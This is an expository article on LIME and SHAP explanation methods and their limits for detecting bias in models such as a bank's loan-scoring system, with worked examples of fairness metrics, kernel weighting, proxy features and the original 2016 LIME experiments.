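# LIME and related explanation methods as tools for detecting bias in deployed models

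## Kinds of bias in a model and what an explanation can show

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and uses the simple model as the explanation. A related method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs using Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. Both methods give each input, or feature, a number called a feature attribution for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Analysts mostly use these methods on black-box models, whose outputs they can observe but whose workings are too complex or too closed to read.

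People often use explanation methods to look for bias. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, analysed 175 articles that connect explanation methods with fairness. They found the literature highly optimistic, and often vague about which kind of fairness an explanation was supposed to serve. This vagueness is harmful because people use "bias" for several different faults, and a method that exposes one can miss another.

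### A lender's scoring model

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) gives a formal example of a bank that screens loan applications. For each past borrower, the bank has a set of features X (income, debts, time in the present job, size of the loan) and a label Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The bank uses these records to train a scoring model p(X) that estimates Pr(Y = 1 | X), the chance that someone with features X will repay. It approves every applicant whose score is above a threshold it has chosen. Once deployed, the model scores applicants whose outcomes are not yet known.

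Sex, race and similar characteristics are protected attributes, meaning the law restricts their use in decisions. Hurlin and colleagues assume that the bank leaves them out of X to comply with banking regulation.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example of an explanation of such a model. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany, computed SHAP values for refused applicants, and had a language model turn the three largest into prose. One applicant had a predicted 70% likelihood of being a bad risk. The length of the loan counted most against this person, who had asked for 48 months, while approved applicants averaged about 18. A current-account balance of under 200 Deutschmarks counted second most, and credit history counted in the applicant's favour. The explanation does not mention sex, age or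 foreign-worker status because the researchers withheld all three from the model, and a feature that a model never receives gets no SHAP value.

### Five faults under one name

The simplest kind of bias is direct use of a protected attribute, as when the lender's model takes sex as an input and lowers women's scores. US lawyers call intended or direct discrimination disparate treatment. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) optimistically claims that if SHAP or LIME shows that gender contributed most to the refusal of a home loan, this "reveals a clear bias that must be corrected". That is often true, but Hurlin and colleagues point to car insurance, where women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history. An insurer that ignores sex therefore charges women too much.

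After the column for sex is deleted, other features still carry information about sex. A permitted feature that does this is called a proxy. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much information remains by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from all the other features. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second model reached 0.93 for gender on Adult, a standard dataset of US census incomes, and 0.69 for race on Compas, a dataset about reoffending. No single feature has to reveal the attribute, since, as Hurlin and colleagues note, income, sector and employment history can together reveal an applicant's gender.

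According to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), a proxy among a model's inputs generally amounts to discrimination only if the model uses it, meaning that the feature causally affects the prediction. Proxy use is still hard to judge when the feature is also a good predictor. Income, for example, may differ between men and women and also predict repayment well. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) makes the more general point that if the target is itself associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, therefore count reliance on a proxy as bias only when nobody can justify it legally or ethically, which statistics alone cannot determine.

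A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task. Suppose the bank's most prosperous branch used its own application form, and the form's serial number ended up among the features. The model could learn to predict repayment from this number. If the bank then moved every branch to a single form, scores would shift even though the applicants were no more or less likely to repay. This error need not hurt one protected group more than another, so it may not be an injustice unless the signal is unevenly distributed across groups.

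Then there are unequal decisions or errors between groups, whatever their cause. These are what group metrics measure.

The remaining fault is in the target label. The bank can observe whether people repaid only if somebody chose to lend to them, a problem called selective labels. In other fields, the label records a human judgement or an arrest, and reflects the habits of whoever made it. Ceccon and colleagues measured the effect of faulty labels by deliberately corrupting them. In the Adult data, they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training set as low earners, then tested the resulting model on untouched data. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women whom the model correctly identified rose from 0.08 to 0.21. When they relabelled all the high-earning women, the gap reached 0.55.

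Changing a fifth of the labels in the same way in a second census dataset, on employment and ethnicity, hardly moved the gap, which stayed at 0.05. The proxies in that dataset were weak, with an AUC of 0.68. The small effect is consistent with this, because a model can learn a prejudice in the labels against a group only if the features let it identify the group. Skewed labels and strong proxies are therefore much worse together than separately.

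A skewed label also differs from an accurate label that reflects an unequal society. If women repay loans less often because employers pay them less, records showing this are correct. Fahimi and colleagues call this societal bias and argue that repairing the model cannot remove it.

### Putting numbers on unequal treatment

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the bank, and we know how each person will eventually behave, which would be impossible in practice.

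| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 42 |
| Would repay | 80 | 70 |
| Would repay, and approved | 56 | 35 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between approval rates:

Pr(approved | A) − Pr(approved | B) = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

Researchers commonly treat a difference below 0.1 as acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) also uses this cut-off, but describes it as a research convention with no legal force.

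The disparate-impact ratio divides one of these rates by the other: 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The usual cut-off is 0.80, the "four-fifths rule", which comes from US guidelines on hiring rather than lending. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the text of those guidelines. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, though smaller differences can also count and very small samples may be inconclusive. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned the rule into a definition for machine learning, but noted that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity. Many credit models predict default, so their "positive" outcome is the bad one. The same bank refuses 40 people in group A and 58 in group B, which gives a ratio of 1.45 for refusals, and anyone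 checking only that the figure exceeds 0.80 would pass the model.

Neither number takes account of who deserved the loan. The equal opportunity difference does. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group:

Pr(approved | would repay, A) − Pr(approved | would repay, B) = 56/80 − 35/70 = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

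Some researchers subtract in the opposite order. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) subtracts the other group's rate from the disadvantaged group's rate, so the same disadvantage would appear there as −0.20.

Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity can count against a perfectly accurate model, and the table illustrates this. Such a model would approve exactly the 80 applicants in one group and the 70 in the other who repay. Its demographic parity difference would be 0.10, right at the conventional limit, even though it misjudged nobody. Its equal opportunity difference would be zero.

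The bank can answer the 20-point gap by pointing to repayment among the people it approved, where 56 of 60 in group A repay (93%) but only 35 of 42 in group B (83%). By that measure, it has hardly been strict with group B. Both calculations are correct. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) cites the impossibility results behind such disputes: in general, a model cannot equalise approval rates, error rates and the reliability of its predictions across groups all at once, and the choice among them is a matter of values.

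Whether a gap in approval rates could be due to chance also depends on sample size. Hurlin and colleagues recommend a formal test over a fixed cut-off, and for approval rates their test reduces to the ordinary chi-squared test of independence. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 42 of 100 in another are approved, the test statistic is 6.5, well above the 3.8 needed at the 5% level. With 30 and 21 approvals out of 50, each group's rate is unchanged but the statistic drops to 3.2, too low to rule out chance.

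### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as a single refusal, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. LIME and SHAP both produce local explanations, but analysts often average SHAP values into a global ranking of features. This averaging can hide a feature's influence on a subset of cases. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a study of US mortgage data by Babaei and colleagues, who found that race seemed to have limited influence across the full sample but was highly influential among applications for large loans.

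LIME and SHAP are also both post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes the explanation after training. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds and subtracts points. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for such models in 2019. According to Deck and colleagues, her reasons were that post hoc explanations of a black box are unfaithful to the original model and give no direct insight into how it works. A rule list does not have this problem, because the rules are the decision process.

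Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, says black boxes remain the dominant practice because it is difficult to reduce complex data to a few meaningful features and because many people believe black boxes are more accurate. Readability comes in degrees, since nobody can follow a decision tree with too many branches. A readable model can also be unfair; for example, a scorecard that openly deducts points for career breaks may refuse more women than men.

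### What attributions and group metrics can each detect

A feature attribution measures which inputs moved a score, while a group metric records who received which decision. Most of what explanations can and cannot do about bias follows from this difference, which is easy to overlook because reports use the word "fairness" for both.

Deck and colleagues conclude that low importance of a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness. The bank's model never receives the protected attribute, so that attribute has zero attribution for all 200 applicants, yet the 18-point gap in approval rates remains. A different bank might deliberately feed group membership into its model to equalize the two groups' approval rates. The high attribution to group membership would then suggest bias, even though the demographic parity difference would be zero.

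Group metrics have the opposite limitation. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership, not on the features. Two models that depend on the features in quite different ways can therefore produce identical figures. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but debt counts more heavily against one and income counts more in favour of the other. Comparing approvals would not reveal this unequal treatment.

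Some recent work combines the two methods by dividing the gap among the features. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues did this with census income data. By most of their measures, age and weekly hours counted against women, and marital status counted against men. The calculation still requires a record of each person's group.

In principle, then, each could reveal the following.

| Fault | Feature attribution | Group metric |
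|---|---|---|
| Use of a protected attribute | Yes, if the attribute is an input | Only a resulting gap |
| Use of a proxy | The feature's influence, but not its link to the group | Only a resulting gap |
| Spurious signal | Yes, if the reader recognises it as irrelevant | Only if it affects groups unequally |
| Unequal decisions or errors | No | Yes |
| Skewed label | No | Not reliably |

Attributions have the clearest advantage in detecting spurious signals. Anyone at the bank who saw a form's serial number at the top of an explanation would know that something was wrong, without any data on sex or race. Proxies are harder to detect, because somebody who sees "postcode" in an explanation can't tell that it is a proxy without comparing postcodes with where different groups live.

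Skewed labels can undermine both fairness metrics and attributions. Suppose the bank refused 35 people in group B who would have repaid, and a credit bureau wrongly lists 20 of them as defaulters. The records now show 50 good payers in that group, of whom the bank approved 35. This 70% approval rate matches group A's, so the equal opportunity difference is now zero, even though no decision has changed. The demographic parity difference is still 18 points because it doesn't use labels, but it cannot distinguish bad records from real differences in repayment. Attributions would show the model relying on whatever features predict the bureau's entries, and those features could look legitimate.

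In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi and Drobina (2021) found that many prominent explanation tools lack features that could be critical for detecting bias, and Deck and colleagues quote their conclusion that LIME cannot detect biased data. Ceccon and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the model separates good payers from bad ones less well in one group than in the other, as it would if wrong labels had made them harder to tell apart. A group can also be harder to predict when its labels are correct, so a poor result is a reason to check how the labels were produced.

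## Computing a LIME explanation

To explain why a model refused one applicant, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the feature attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure for text and images, and the public software also handles tables, the usual form of a credit application. An outside auditor can run LIME on a closed model if its owner permits several thousand queries per case.

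### From one case to a list of weights

A model's inputs may mean nothing to a reader. Many text classifiers, for instance, turn each word into a long string of numbers. LIME therefore also describes the case as a list of parts, each marked as present (1) or absent (0). Ribeiro and colleagues call this list the interpretable representation. The parts are distinct words for a text, columns for a table row, and superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) for an image. Every part is present in the case being explained, so its list is all ones.

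LIME then makes perturbations by switching parts of the input off at random. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, explain that for a document, the software chooses how many distinct words to delete, anywhere from one to all of them, then picks that many at random and removes every occurrence of each. The average copy loses about half its vocabulary. For an image, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the software hides each superpixel with probability one half by painting it over with its average colour.

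The colour used to replace a superpixel affects what an explanation can find. If a superpixel is almost uniform, filling it with its average colour hardly changes the image, so its weight will be near zero even if the model depends on it. A classifier's reliance on a plain black border around some X-rays might therefore go unnoticed. Garreau and Mardaoui also calculated the weights for a simple detector that responds only when the whole of some shape is visible. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1. If the shape is spread over four, each gets about one-eighth, so a large spurious signal can look fainter than a small one.

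LIME next runs the model on every copy and records the score, usually the probability of one class. By default, the standard LIME software makes 5,000 copies of a text or a table row and 1,000 of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and that explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

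Some copies are so badly damaged that they reveal little about the original case. LIME therefore gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

The original has D = 0, so its weight is 1. The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly the weight drops as D increases. For text and images, the software measures distance by the angle between the two lists of ones and zeros. With the default settings, a copy that has lost half its parts has about half the original's weight, and one that has lost nine-tenths has about 2% of it.

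A formula with a weight for every word of a long review would be unreadable, so LIME keeps only K features. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. A heavy enough penalty makes every weight zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the formula one after another, and LIME stops when it has K of them. Lasso also shrinks the weights of the features it keeps, so LIME discards those weights and fits new ones by weighted least squares. This method minimises the squared differences between the formula's outputs and the model's scores, with nearby copies counting more.

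### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues put the whole task into one line:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

- x is the case to explain, and ξ(x) is its explanation.
- f is the black-box model, so f(z) is its score for a perturbation z.
- G is the family of simple models allowed as explanations. Here they are linear formulas, which multiply each part's 1 or 0 by a weight and add up the results.
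- g is one member of that family. The winning g is the local surrogate.
- π_x(z) is the weight that perturbation z gets for its closeness to x, as given by the exponential formula above.
- L measures how badly g imitates f near x.
- Ω(g) measures how complicated g is.
- argmin means "the g that makes this total smallest".

For linear explanations, L is the weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

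where z′ is the list of ones and zeros for z, and the sum runs over all the perturbations. Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite if it has more, so K is a strict limit. Finding the exact minimum would mean comparing an enormous number of feature combinations, which is why LIME uses Lasso as a shortcut.

LIME's objective scores an explanation on how closely it imitates the model and how short it is. It contains no term for groups, labels or outcomes, so it applies in the same way to biased and fair models. The user must also choose how to split the case into parts, how to measure distance, how wide to make the kernel and how many features to keep.

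Some defaults in the released software differ from the 2016 paper. The software fits the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large weights. Lasso selection is optional. By default, the software adds features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits all the features and keeps those with the greatest influence.

### Tables

Most models cannot score an application with a missing income, so for tables LIME replaces values instead of deleting them. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default method in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each numerical column into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training data. To make a perturbation, it picks one range at random for each of these columns and draws a value from it. The column counts as present if the new value falls in the same range as the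 applicant's, and as absent otherwise. For a categorical column such as postcode, the software draws a value with probability proportional to its frequency in the training data, and the column counts as present only if the value matches the applicant's.

Two applicants who fall in the same range on every column therefore get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if their scores differ. The approach also works poorly for uncommon categories. If 2% of past borrowers share an applicant's postcode, only about 100 of the 5,000 copies will keep it, and the software must estimate the postcode's effect from those.

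The software samples each column separately, so the samples lose the correlations between columns. Copies of an application may describe a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, or someone with a very low income living at the city's most expensive address. The training data may contain no such people, but the model's scores for them still count towards the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the number of copies is large and the user keeps every feature, a column that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. A clearly non-zero weight for a proxy is therefore good evidence that the model uses it. This benefit comes from sampling each column separately. If LIME varied the columns together, an unused postcode could get some of the weight that belongs to income. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that when the model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's.

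A weight of zero is weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. For a linear model, LIME's weight for income depends on the difference between the average income in the applicant's range and the average in the other ranges. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from £5,000 to £55,000 and the applicant earns £32,000. With four ranges, the applicant's range averages £36,250 and the other three average about £27,900, so income gets a nonzero weight. With five ranges, the applicant's range averages £30,000, and so do the other four together. Income then gets a weight of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four ranges to five brought every weight close to zero. LIME uses four ranges by default, but unevenly distributed values could produce the same cancellation with four.

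Tabular LIME is also less local than its name suggests. Each numerical column keeps its original range in only a quarter of the copies, so the typical copy differs from the applicant on most columns. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that this makes the sample resemble the whole dataset more than the applicant's neighbourhood, and that weighting by distance counterbalances the problem. With the default settings, the weighting helps only slightly. The default kernel width σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and the software uses 2σ² in place of σ² in the formula. A copy that differs from the applicant on every column therefore still has a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of columns.

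### A worked example with a proxy

Suppose the bank's model now outputs the risk of default, so higher scores are worse. It gives a score of 0.80 to an applicant who has missed a payment and lives in a postcode that is a proxy for ethnicity. "Removing" a feature here means replacing it with an ordinary value, such as no missed payment or an unremarkable postcode. The two features have only four combinations, so random sampling is unnecessary.

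| Missed payment | Postcode | Score | Features removed (D) | Weight at σ² = 1 | Weight at σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| kept | removed | 0.70 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| removed | kept | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| removed | removed | 0.60 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The postcode raises the score by 0.10 for someone with a missed payment and lowers it by 0.10 for someone without one. The surrogate has the form

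g = a + b × (missed payment) + c × (postcode)

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is kept and 0 if it is removed. It has room for only one postcode effect, c, so it has to compromise between +0.10 and −0.10. The weights decide where the compromise falls.

The fit is simple enough to do by hand. At the least-squares solution, the errors multiplied by their weights must sum to zero over all four rows, over the two rows that keep the missed payment, and over the two that keep the postcode. The only pattern that satisfies all three conditions is +e, −e, −e, +e, reading down the table. Write w₁ for the weight of a row with one feature removed and w₂ for the weight of the row with both removed. Then

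e = (0.80 − 0.70 − 0.50 + 0.60) / (1 + 2/w₁ + 1/w₂)

b = 0.30 − e(1 + 1/w₁)

c = 0.10 − e(1 + 1/w₁)

At σ² = 1, e is about 0.0033, so b is 0.29 and c is 0.09. At σ² = 4, e is about 0.032. If all four rows count equally, e is 0.05 and the postcode's weight is exactly zero.

| Setting | Missed payment | Postcode | Fit (R²) | Missed payment if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
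| σ² = 4 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| All rows equal | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With σ² = 1, the postcode contributes almost a quarter of the total weight, which gives an auditor reason to find out who lives there. If all rows count equally, the postcode gets no weight and the auditor has no reason to investigate it. Both results are calculated correctly for the same model and applicant. The narrow kernel mostly measures what would happen if this applicant lived elsewhere, while the wide kernel averages the postcode's effect over people with and without missed payments, and here the two effects cancel.

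The first question matters more for this applicant. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.75, the applicant was refused because of the postcode, since the same person at an ordinary address would score 0.70 and get the loan. An explanation that gives the postcode a weight of 0.00 would not show this.

If the user sets K to 1, asking for a single feature, LIME selects the missed payment at every kernel width because it has the larger effect, and leaves the postcode out of the explanation. The remaining weight changes a little, as the last column shows, because LIME refits the formula without the postcode. A reader of this explanation could not tell whether the postcode had no influence or just less than the missed payment.

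R² is the share of the variation in scores, weighted by distance, that the surrogate reproduces. The software returns it with each explanation as a measure of fidelity. Here it falls as the postcode disappears, but only to 0.80, a figure many readers would accept. The remaining fifth of the variation comes entirely from the postcode's opposite effects on the two kinds of applicant.

The exact numbers also depend on how distance is defined. The example sets D equal to the number of features removed, so removing two gives D² = 4. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, defines D as the straight-line distance between the two lists of ones and zeros. D² is then the number of features removed, so removing both gives 2. With this distance and the software's default kernel for two columns, the same four scores would produce weights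 of about 0.22 and 0.02. An auditor who relied on the defaults would probably overlook the postcode.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width. In one review they analysed, the word "came" had a negative weight when the width was about 0.1 and a positive weight when it was above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg found similar sign changes in tabular data and recommend wide kernels to avoid them. Wide kernels also need fewer samples to give stable explanations, but as the example shows, they can average out an effect that decided an individual case. The weights also vary between runs because the perturbations are random, which makes it harder to check whether an explanation is reliable.

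### SHAP

SHAP also measures how the score changes as features are added or removed, but it replaces the choice of kernel width with Shapley's fixed rule for sharing credit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this rule by starting from a baseline score, adding the applicant's features one at a time, and recording how much each addition changes the score. The change can depend on the order in which features are added, so the rule averages over every possible order.

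In the bank's case, take the baseline to be the score with neither feature, 0.60. There are two orders.

| Order | Change from missed payment | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 | 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 |
| Postcode first | 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The baseline and the two values add up to 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.00 = 0.80, the applicant's actual score. For M features the general formula is

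φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, S is a set of the other features, |S| is how many it contains, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive way to divide a prediction among features that has three properties. First, the baseline and the feature effects add up to the model's score, which they call local accuracy. Second, a feature missing from the case has zero effect. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination of features, its assigned effect does not fall. LIME can violate the first and third. In the worked example with all rows weighted equally,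 LIME's formula gives the applicant 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.00 = 0.75, while the model gives 0.80.

The proxy can still disappear despite these properties. SHAP gives the postcode 0.00 because its effects in the two orders cancel, even though a different address would have got this applicant the loan. The result also depends on the baseline. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has also missed a payment but lives at an ordinary address, the baseline is 0.70. The missed payment then gets 0.00 because both people have one, and the postcode gets the whole difference of 0.10. Analysts usually use the model's average score over a dataset as the baseline, so the choice of dataset can affect whether a proxy appears.

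Correlation between features also makes SHAP values harder to interpret. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected score given the known features. Someone's postcode is evidence about their income, so on this definition the postcode can earn credit even if the model uses income alone. In practice, they often simplify the calculation by assuming the features are independent. An unused postcode then gets zero, but only because the method scores improbable combinations of feature values, as tabular LIME does. An auditor who finds a non-zero SHAP value for a proxy needs to know which version of the calculation produced it before concluding that the model uses the feature.

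With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets, so analysts usually estimate the values. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's weighted regression with a different kernel. It forces the formula to match the model exactly when all the features are present and when none are. It gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all the features or hardly any. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three has a weight of 0.25, while a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. LIME's kernel would give the most weight to the copy that keeps three because it is closest to the original.

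In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that switching from LIME's kernel to Kernel SHAP's substantially changes how features share non-linear effects. The postcode's reversal of direction is one such non-linear effect. In the two-feature example, SHAP happens to give the same values as LIME with equal weights, but the two can differ with three or more features.

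Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if neither. They reported that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME. This supports SHAP as a model of how people share out credit, but the participants already knew the rule that produced the score, while an auditor looking for bias is trying to discover it.

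### Choosing a few cases to represent the model

Few people will read thousands of individual explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, or SP-LIME. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and SP-LIME selects up to B explanations that together show as many of the model's important features as possible.

SP-LIME first computes an explanation for every case in a set. It puts the results in a grid W, with a row for each case, a column for each feature, and the size of the feature's weight in each cell, ignoring its sign. The importance of feature j is the square root of its column total:

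Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a selection is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation, with each feature counted once. SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most until it reaches the budget.

Suppose the bank has five explanations and, for simplicity, each cell is 1 if the feature appears and 0 if it doesn't.

| Applicant | Missed payment | Income | Loan length | Postcode |
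|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks applicant 2 first, for a coverage of 5.15. Applicants 1, 3 and 4 would then add no coverage, but applicant 5 would add 1.00, so SP-LIME picks applicant 5 second. The reader therefore sees the postcode, even though it appeared in only one of the five explanations. Two applicants picked at random would include applicant 5 only 40% of the time.

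Finding the best selection is computationally hard for large sets, but this step-by-step method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. By default, the software draws 1,000 cases at random, explains them all and returns five, which takes five million queries to the model at 5,000 perturbations per case. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an importance formula for text but left images for later work, because a superpixel in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

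SP-LIME's measure of coverage has a serious drawback for detecting bias because the grid ignores signs. A postcode that raises one applicant's risk score and a postcode that lowers another's count as the same feature. Once the selection includes the first, the second adds no coverage, so the reader may never see the contrast. SP-LIME also can't recover anything that the individual explanations left out. If a wide kernel or a small K has removed the postcode from every row, its column contains only zeros.

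### Two limits stated in 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that some interpretable representations cannot express what a model is doing. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so hiding patches does not isolate it, and no list of patches can show that the colour was the reason. Some sources of bias are also properties of the whole input. A medical model might recognise a particular hospital by the overall brightness of its scans, or a recruitment model might favour long applications. Deleting any one word from an application would barely change its length, so LIME would give small weights to many unrelated words, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

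They also warned that a model may be too nonlinear, even close to the case, for any short linear formula to approximate it. They suggested estimating the explanation's fidelity on the perturbations and showing the estimate to the user. This can reveal a bad fit, but an explanation can fit fairly well overall and still miss the effect an auditor cares about, as in the bank's example, where R² was 0.80.

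Researchers have since modified LIME to address both problems. Knab and colleagues list nearly fifty variants. One uses an image-segmentation model to divide pictures into more meaningful pieces, and another replaces words with similar ones so that the altered sentences still make sense. To deal with curvature, some variants fit a quadratic formula or a decision tree instead of a straight line. A tree could represent the bank's model exactly by splitting applicants according to whether they have missed a payment and giving each branch its own postcode effect. There is little basis for choosing among the variants, because Knab and colleagues found that about half the methods lacked public code and that many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME.

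## What the 2016 paper claimed and tested

Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME as a way to decide when to trust machine learning, using "trust" in two senses. People trust a prediction if they are willing to act on it, as a doctor might treat a patient for flu because a model predicted flu. People trust a model if they expect it to behave reasonably once deployed. The researchers meant a single LIME explanation to help people judge a prediction, and a varied set of explanations, chosen by SP-LIME, to help them judge a model.

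Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that explanations help people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models, improve a bad model, and see why a model is bad. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which they kept out of training. This data normally comes from the same source as the training data, so a clue that exists only in that source raises accuracy on both. They cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the label. The correlation is very hard to spot from the raw data or the predictions, but an explanation would list the ID number as a reason for the prediction, and a reader would easily notice it.

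LIME shows what the model used, and the argument depends on the reader knowing enough to judge whether the model should have used it. Ribeiro and colleagues also required that the explanations be faithful to the model and easy to understand, and they recommended using them in addition to accuracy figures.

None of the four claims concerns discrimination. Every fault the researchers planted or found was a spurious signal, and no experiment compared how a model treated different groups of people.

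### Simulated readers

In three of the experiments, fixed rules stood in for a human reader. The data were 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative. LIME used 15,000 perturbations per review and returned ten words. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

- A "greedy" method deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes or ten words are gone.
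- A method called Parzen fits a smooth approximation to the whole model and picks the ten words to which the approximation is most sensitive.
- The last method picks ten words at random.

The researchers first checked whether LIME finds the words a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that could use at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. They then measured recall, the share of those words that appeared in the explanation. Ribeiro's dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), retells the 2016 experiments and gives the exact percentages.

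| Method | Books, logistic regression | Books, decision tree | DVDs, logistic regression | DVDs, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.4 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Greedy | 64.3 | 37.0 | 63.4 | 47.6 |
| Parzen | 72.8 | 78.9 | 60.8 | 80.6 |
| LIME | 92.1 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 97.8 |

The greedy method did badly on decision trees because removing one word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME's recall of over 90% is good evidence that it can find the features a small model uses. But recall does not measure the size or sign of the weights, and it does not penalise extra words. If a model used four words in a review, an explanation listing those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The researchers also had to use models simple enough to read directly, so that they had an answer to check against. A black box that combines hundreds of words is harder to explain.

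Next, the researchers simulated a reader deciding whether to trust a prediction. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. The simulated reader knew which words were untrustworthy. Given a LIME explanation, the reader removed those words from LIME's formula and distrusted the prediction if the formula's answer changed. The researchers scored the reader's decisions with F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of deserving predictions that the reader trusted. Across four kinds of model and both sets of reviews, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7, Parzen between 81.7 and 94.3, greedy between 45.0 and 58.1, and random words between 14 and 15.

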